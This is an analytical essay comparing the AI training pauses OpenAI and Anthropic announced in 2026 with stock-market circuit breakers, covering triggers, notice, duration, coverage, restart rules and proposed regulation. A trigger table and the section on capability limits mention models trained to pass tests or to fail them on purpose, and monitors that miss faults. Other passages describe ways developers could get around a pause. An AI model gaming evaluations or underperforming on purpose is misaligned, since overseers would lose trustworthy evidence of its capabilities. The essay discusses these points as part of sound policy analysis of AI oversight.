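| Pause | Pretraining | RL | Internal use of frontier models | Smaller runs and other research | Service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | No stop announced | Stopped on the latest models for deployment | Partly stopped | Continued | Continued |
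| Anthropic, late summer | No stop announced | Higher-risk environments stopped | No stop announced | No general stop announced | Continued |
| OpenAI, September | Unclear | Stopped on the most capable models | Stopped, at least with tools | Unclear | Continued |
| Anthropic, November–January | Stopped for the next model | No stop announced | Continued, with a 14-day wait for some research uses of new models | Continued | Continued |

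The easiest switch during Anthropic's current delay is from pretraining to RL, since Anthropic can use chips reserved for the new model to improve existing models. Its transfer of technical staff to safety work makes this harder. According to 爱范儿, those moving include several senior team leaders, and dozens of others had moved over the previous few months. OpenAI's summer pause allowed the opposite switch, from RL to pretraining.

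Companies can also use idle chips to run inference for more customers. This is probably the safest use, because it gives people more access to models that already exist. But the AI Futures Project describes how a developer could use inference to get around the pause. An outside company could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data or attempt RL tasks, then grade the results and send them back to the developer. The developer could also train on records of its customers' use. To prevent both, the group proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

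Algorithm research is harder to stop, because people can do much of it with small experiments or none. The AI Futures Project expects developers' staff to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, even if every chip had to be used to serve outside customers. Anthropic has let its smaller internal research continue during the delay, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic has also begun to check major new algorithms for their effects on alignment and monitoring before using them in training. These checks could keep a risky idea out of the January run, though they won't stop the research.

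Finally, activity can move from public release to internal use. Anthropic did not plan to sell Model 2, but a company can still use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. *America First* describes this as an advantage, because American companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much, and so keep their lead. It could also be a serious drawback for safety, because the most capable models would be doing the most sensitive work where outsiders can see the least. In its August report, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those of earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

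OpenAI's September pause did most to close this route, while Anthropic's 14-day wait closes only part of it, and only briefly.

### When moving the work adds to the risk

If OpenAI postpones a run and an equally careful company does an equally risky one instead, the total risk stays about the same. The risk increases if the work moves to a less careful developer, or if the pause makes everyone less careful.

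In February 2026, Anthropic used the first possibility to justify dropping its commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is a good argument against dropping out of the race, but a weaker one against a pause of a few weeks, which may not change who leads.

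A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the same idea. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping for good would then double the risk from 20% to 40%. A short pause is a different bet, because it only sometimes lets the rival get there first. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and let *x* be the number of percentage points by which the pause reduces Anthropic's own risk. The pause lowers the total risk if

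*x* > 20*q* / (1 − *q*)

| Chance that the pause lets the rival get there first | Cut in Anthropic's own risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point |
| 25% | 7 points |
| 50% | 20 points, which is all of it |

A pause has to achieve very little to be worthwhile if the company is well ahead, but in a close race even an excellent safety programme may not justify one. This reasoning assumes that the company is right to think itself safer than its rival. If both companies believe they are the safer one, both will conclude that they should keep going.

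A pause can also make the race closer, which may tempt both companies to cut corners. Suppose the leader is 13 weeks ahead and needs four weeks to test each new model properly, which it can do without being overtaken. After one complete six-week pause, its lead is seven weeks, and it can still run the full test. After a second, its lead is one week, and the same test would put it three weeks behind. If it skips the test and the rival responds by skipping its own, the two pauses will have provided 12 weeks for safety work early on, but the more dangerous models that come later will go untested.

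Companies don't always respond to a close race in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer, when each was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong reason to show fast progress. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic then went public on 19 November. It announced its pretraining delay 11 days later, when OpenAI's best model was roughly level with its own.

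## Trigger, notice, length, coverage and restart

A rule for training pauses must specify what starts a pause, how much warning developers get, how long the pause lasts, whom it binds, and who ends it and on what evidence. American exchanges set all of these terms for market-wide halts in advance, whereas in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each set most of them only for itself, after it had stopped.

### What starts a pause

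An exchange can base a halt on how far a price has moved or on how volatile it is. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* compares the two in a model of the magnet effect. The model predicts that volatility rises less before a halt triggered at a preset level of volatility than before one triggered at a preset price.

One likely reason is that a price limit stays close once the price nears it. If the S&P 500 has fallen 6% by noon, a halt can remain one percentage point away for hours, even if trading calms, giving anyone afraid of being locked in plenty of time to sell. With a volatility limit, the danger of a halt passes when the market calms. But frightened selling also raises volatility, so a volatility limit could still push the market toward a halt to some extent. The finding is theoretical, but Limit Up-Limit Down already works similarly. It compares a stock's price with its average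 over the last five minutes, so a stock can lose 20% in a day without a halt if it falls slowly enough.

Most proposals would stop AI training when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. A rule could also stop training when capability rises too fast. The best score on the Epoch index has been rising by about 3.5 points a quarter, so a regulator might, for example, pause training after a rise of 7 points in a quarter. Developers would then have a reason to spread out their progress, including any they had stored during an earlier pause. But developers release large improvements all at once, which makes the index jump, and slow progress can still produce a dangerous model. A speed limit could therefore only supplement a limit on capability.

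| Trigger | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in a training run | Inspectors who can see the chips | Better methods get more capability from the same computing power |
| Measured capability | Testers with access to the model | Developers can train a model to pass, or to fail on purpose |
| Security alert | People with access to the company's records | Monitors miss some faults |
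| Date | Anyone | The date has no connection with danger |

Computing power is the easiest of these to define. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to defining a limit on the computing power used in training, but they expect that defining a limit on measured capability will take significant work.

A fixed limit on computing power, however, would go out of date, as the first circuit breakers did. Those became too tight as the Dow rose, while a computing limit would become too loose because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of calculations. Exchanges now update their limits daily from the previous close. To update a computing limit, a regulator would have to estimate how much capability a given amount of computing now produces, which is much harder than looking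 up a closing price.

A capability limit measures danger more directly, but somebody has to choose the score that triggers a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* does not set one. The threshold should be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that it lets a dangerous model through. The paper also predicts that some developers will train their models to pass the tests. It suggests keeping the test questions private, revealing little about the method, and using long tests that involve people at several stages. European exchanges that keep their halt limits secret make the same trade-off, since a hidden limit is harder to exploit but also harder for outsiders to check.

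An alert, like those behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responds to something a model has actually done, but it usually concerns a single run.

### How much warning developers get

Nolan reported after the summer pauses that Steven Adler had called for predictable, verifiable pacing. One problem with this is that people exploit limits they can predict, as large investors did when they pushed Chinese stocks up to their daily ceilings.

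Adler's demand is compatible with this evidence if developers know the rule but not the date. Traders know that a 7% fall will stop the market, but not when one will happen. A developer in that position can keep its tests and investigators ready all year, but it can't plan a rush for the last week before a pause.

A known rule also lets developers use pauses against each other. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, or one that is behind might do so to catch up. It recommends transparent tests that other researchers can examine. It also recommends channels for whistleblowers, because several teams would probably have to cooperate to raise a false alarm. But it is easier to train a model to pass transparent tests, so this advice conflicts with the advice to keep the questions private. Showing the tests only to an outside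 auditor would reduce the conflict but make everyone depend on the auditor.

Developers can prepare for a pause without knowing its date. The same paper passes on advice to plan which other projects would use the idle computers and to avoid promising release dates. A company that hasn't promised customers a date is under less pressure to restart early. Reusing the idle computers is riskier, because a project that produces training data would add to the overhang.

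### How long it lasts

A market-wide halt in the United States lasts 15 minutes at the lower two levels, whether or not traders have understood the news by then. Halts in single stocks can be extended. After a five-minute Limit Up-Limit Down halt, the listing exchange checks whether an auction can reopen the stock. If some market orders would go unfilled, or the price would fall outside a set range, the exchange extends the halt by five minutes, widens the range and tries again.

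The AI equivalent would be a pause that has a minimum length, is reviewed regularly, and continues until the evidence is good enough. Anthropic's pretraining delay comes close because the company can extend it, but Anthropic does not appear to have said what evidence would end it.

A small calculation shows what reviews can gain. Suppose a safety assessment takes 5 days if it finds nothing, and 45 days if it finds a fault that staff have to investigate and repair. With a review every 14 days, training resumes on day 14 in the good case and day 56 in the bad one. If 30% of assessments find a fault, the average pause lasts

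0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 56 = 26.6 days

A fixed pause of that length would delay a sound model for nearly 13 days longer than the reviews would, and it would end 18 days before staff had finished repairing a faulty one.

But an exchange and a developer should treat extensions differently. The exchange accepts a wider range of prices with each extension because it aims to reopen at whatever price buyers and sellers agree on. A developer that relaxed its safety standard at each review would eventually restart just because it had waited. *Coordinated Pausing* instead suggests that a model may have to pass harder and more varied tests to restart than the ones it failed. That makes sense because a developer can adjust a model to pass a familiar test without removing the fault.

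Open-ended pauses also give developers a stronger incentive to hide bad results than short pauses do, because people have more reason to avoid a long halt.

### Whom it binds

American regulators learned from the 1987 crash that linked markets have to stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out in 2023 how AI developers might do the same, and their scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* was the first to go into detail. It has five steps:

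1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
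4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
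| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett thought the version with a shared auditor struck the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They also thought the law should eventually require pauses, but they doubted that developers would sign a binding contract with each other. A company that did sign could still break the contract and pay the penalty, which might be cheaper than pausing.

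In all four versions, the pause covers models "similar" to the one that failed, but Alaga and Schuett left open how to measure similarity. An exchange can list the products it will halt. Two AI models, however, may share a dangerous ability despite having different designs and data, so a developer could always argue that its own model was different.

Pausing together may also be illegal. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Rivals who agree to pause development together could break both. To reduce this risk, Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer decide on its own to commit to pausing, without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor tell competitors about a failed test so that they don't have to speak directly.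 They warn that an American court might still reject the defence that an anticompetitive agreement was good for the public. A law requiring the pause would be the surest way to avoid this problem.

### Pauses imposed by government

The AI Futures Project published four options for US regulation in August 2026. It proposes introducing them roughly in order of difficulty, but using only one of the middle two.

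| Option | Example of the rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers or leave it idle | Researchers keep finding more efficient methods |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research | Telling safety research from capabilities research |
| Only older models for AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Deciding which uses count as AI research |
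| Maximum risk | No more than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month | Estimating the risk |

The pause is a stopgap that the group thinks the government could impose with almost no preparation, then replace when rules that allow training are ready. Training would therefore resume when the regulators were ready, whether or not anyone had learned more about the models.

To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research under the minimum shares, the group would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from that 25% of their computing power. A company that secretly used it to improve its models would pay for all the work but share the benefit with every competitor. However, safety researchers might avoid working on the company's newest methods for fear of giving them away.

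The group considers a limit on risk the best of the four if assessors could apply it well. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing designs that are slower but easier to monitor. But a computing limit treats every company alike, whereas risk estimates depend on judgement. Companies would therefore press assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

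In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in more detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
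- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
- **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. That is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out.

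Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to pacing AI development by limiting computing power, but prefers to block the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build them. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development, but his preferred approach would pause particular models when their safeguards fall short and let training resume when the safeguards catch up.

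Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" by the government, as quoted in Stanton's article. Complying with the law would not shield a company from lawsuits, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. A developer that restarted with official approval could therefore still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

Inspectors need ways to detect cheating to enforce any of these rules. Barnett and colleagues list the tools a government would need to stop models from being trained, improved after training or run, and rate how ready each tool is. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and protect whistleblowers. The least ready tools, which lack even a working prototype, include devices built into chips to report their location or restrict their use, and software that monitors what the chips are doing.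 All five plans they examine for halting dangerous AI depend on substantial control over computing power, and most also rely on some of these unready tools.

Those ratings date from July 2025, and the plans mostly concern worldwide halts lasting years. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for a short pause within one country, and that harsh penalties combined with whistleblower interviews might work even without the auditors. An agreement between the United States and China would need much more robust tools, because each government could interfere with equipment in its own data centres.

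The agreement that companies have signed commits them to much less. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee it all.

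None of the four layers requires anyone to stop training. The nearest provision is a duty to fix problems, which a company could try to do while the run continues. The Accord also carries no legal penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

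### Who decides on a restart

Stock markets resume trading by a fixed procedure that no single trader can speed up. Deciding whether AI training can resume takes more discretion. *Coordinated Pausing* predicts that the decision will involve technical, social and organisational evidence, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever the evidence. It also predicts that without a binding rule, other developers will want to resume before the developer whose model failed. They would then have more time to train, but less information about what went wrong.

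Anthropic once had a rule that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this rule was in the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which defined the levels and the safeguards each required. Presumably Anthropic would have resumed once the safeguards were ready, so the same evidence would have determined both when to stop and when to restart.

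On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy, which dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Mowshowitz also points out that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company and cited the dropped commitment as one of its reasons.

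Anthropic has since paused some training twice on its own, so it evidently sees a point in some unilateral pauses. But it chose both pauses when it judged the consequences acceptable. A commitment to pause matters most when a company would rather continue, and Anthropic no longer has one for that situation. Its November measures do not replace that commitment, because Amodei describes them as experiments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A promise to pause if competitors also did would have addressed the company's objection about falling behind, though someone would have had to verify that they had all stopped.

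Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should have no part in shaping its own rules, even if its leaders mean well. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, and that Anthropic would revise any proposal that got in its way. Karpf wrote this in September, after the February change.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Pay is also a problem, because Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, while one who is paid as much by people invested in Anthropic is hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen,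 the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

By November Amodei agreed with part of this. Stanton quotes the essay's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. The remaining dispute is over how much influence companies should have over the law.

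Stock exchanges draft many of their own halt rules, but the SEC has to approve them, and the rules then bind every trader. An exchange earns money from trading, so it is not neutral, but halting a falling stock does not cause it large losses. A developer that sets the terms of its own pause is more like a trader who decides when to reopen their own account.

Giving the decision to a government would not guarantee a stricter rule. Alaga and Schuett warned that regulators might face pressure to interpret a pause requirement in the industry's favour, and Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation. An outside decision-maker therefore also needs its own evidence from testers who don't depend on the company for access or pay, and almost no testers are that independent now.

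| | US market-wide halt | OpenAI's pause of July and August 2026 | Coordinated pause required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | OpenAI's decision after the Hugging Face breach | A frontier model fails tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Notice | Everyone knows the limits, but not the day | None; the public learned of it afterwards | Developers know the rule, but not the day |
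| Length | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Two weeks for most of the paused RL, longer for the largest run | Until the model and its safeguards reach a safety threshold |
| Coverage and enforcement | All US stocks, options and stock-index futures; binding on every exchange | Some work at one company; no outside enforcement | Similar models at every frontier developer; a regulator can impose fines |
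| Restart | By the clock, then an auction sets each price | OpenAI, on its own review | The regulator, on an auditor's advice |
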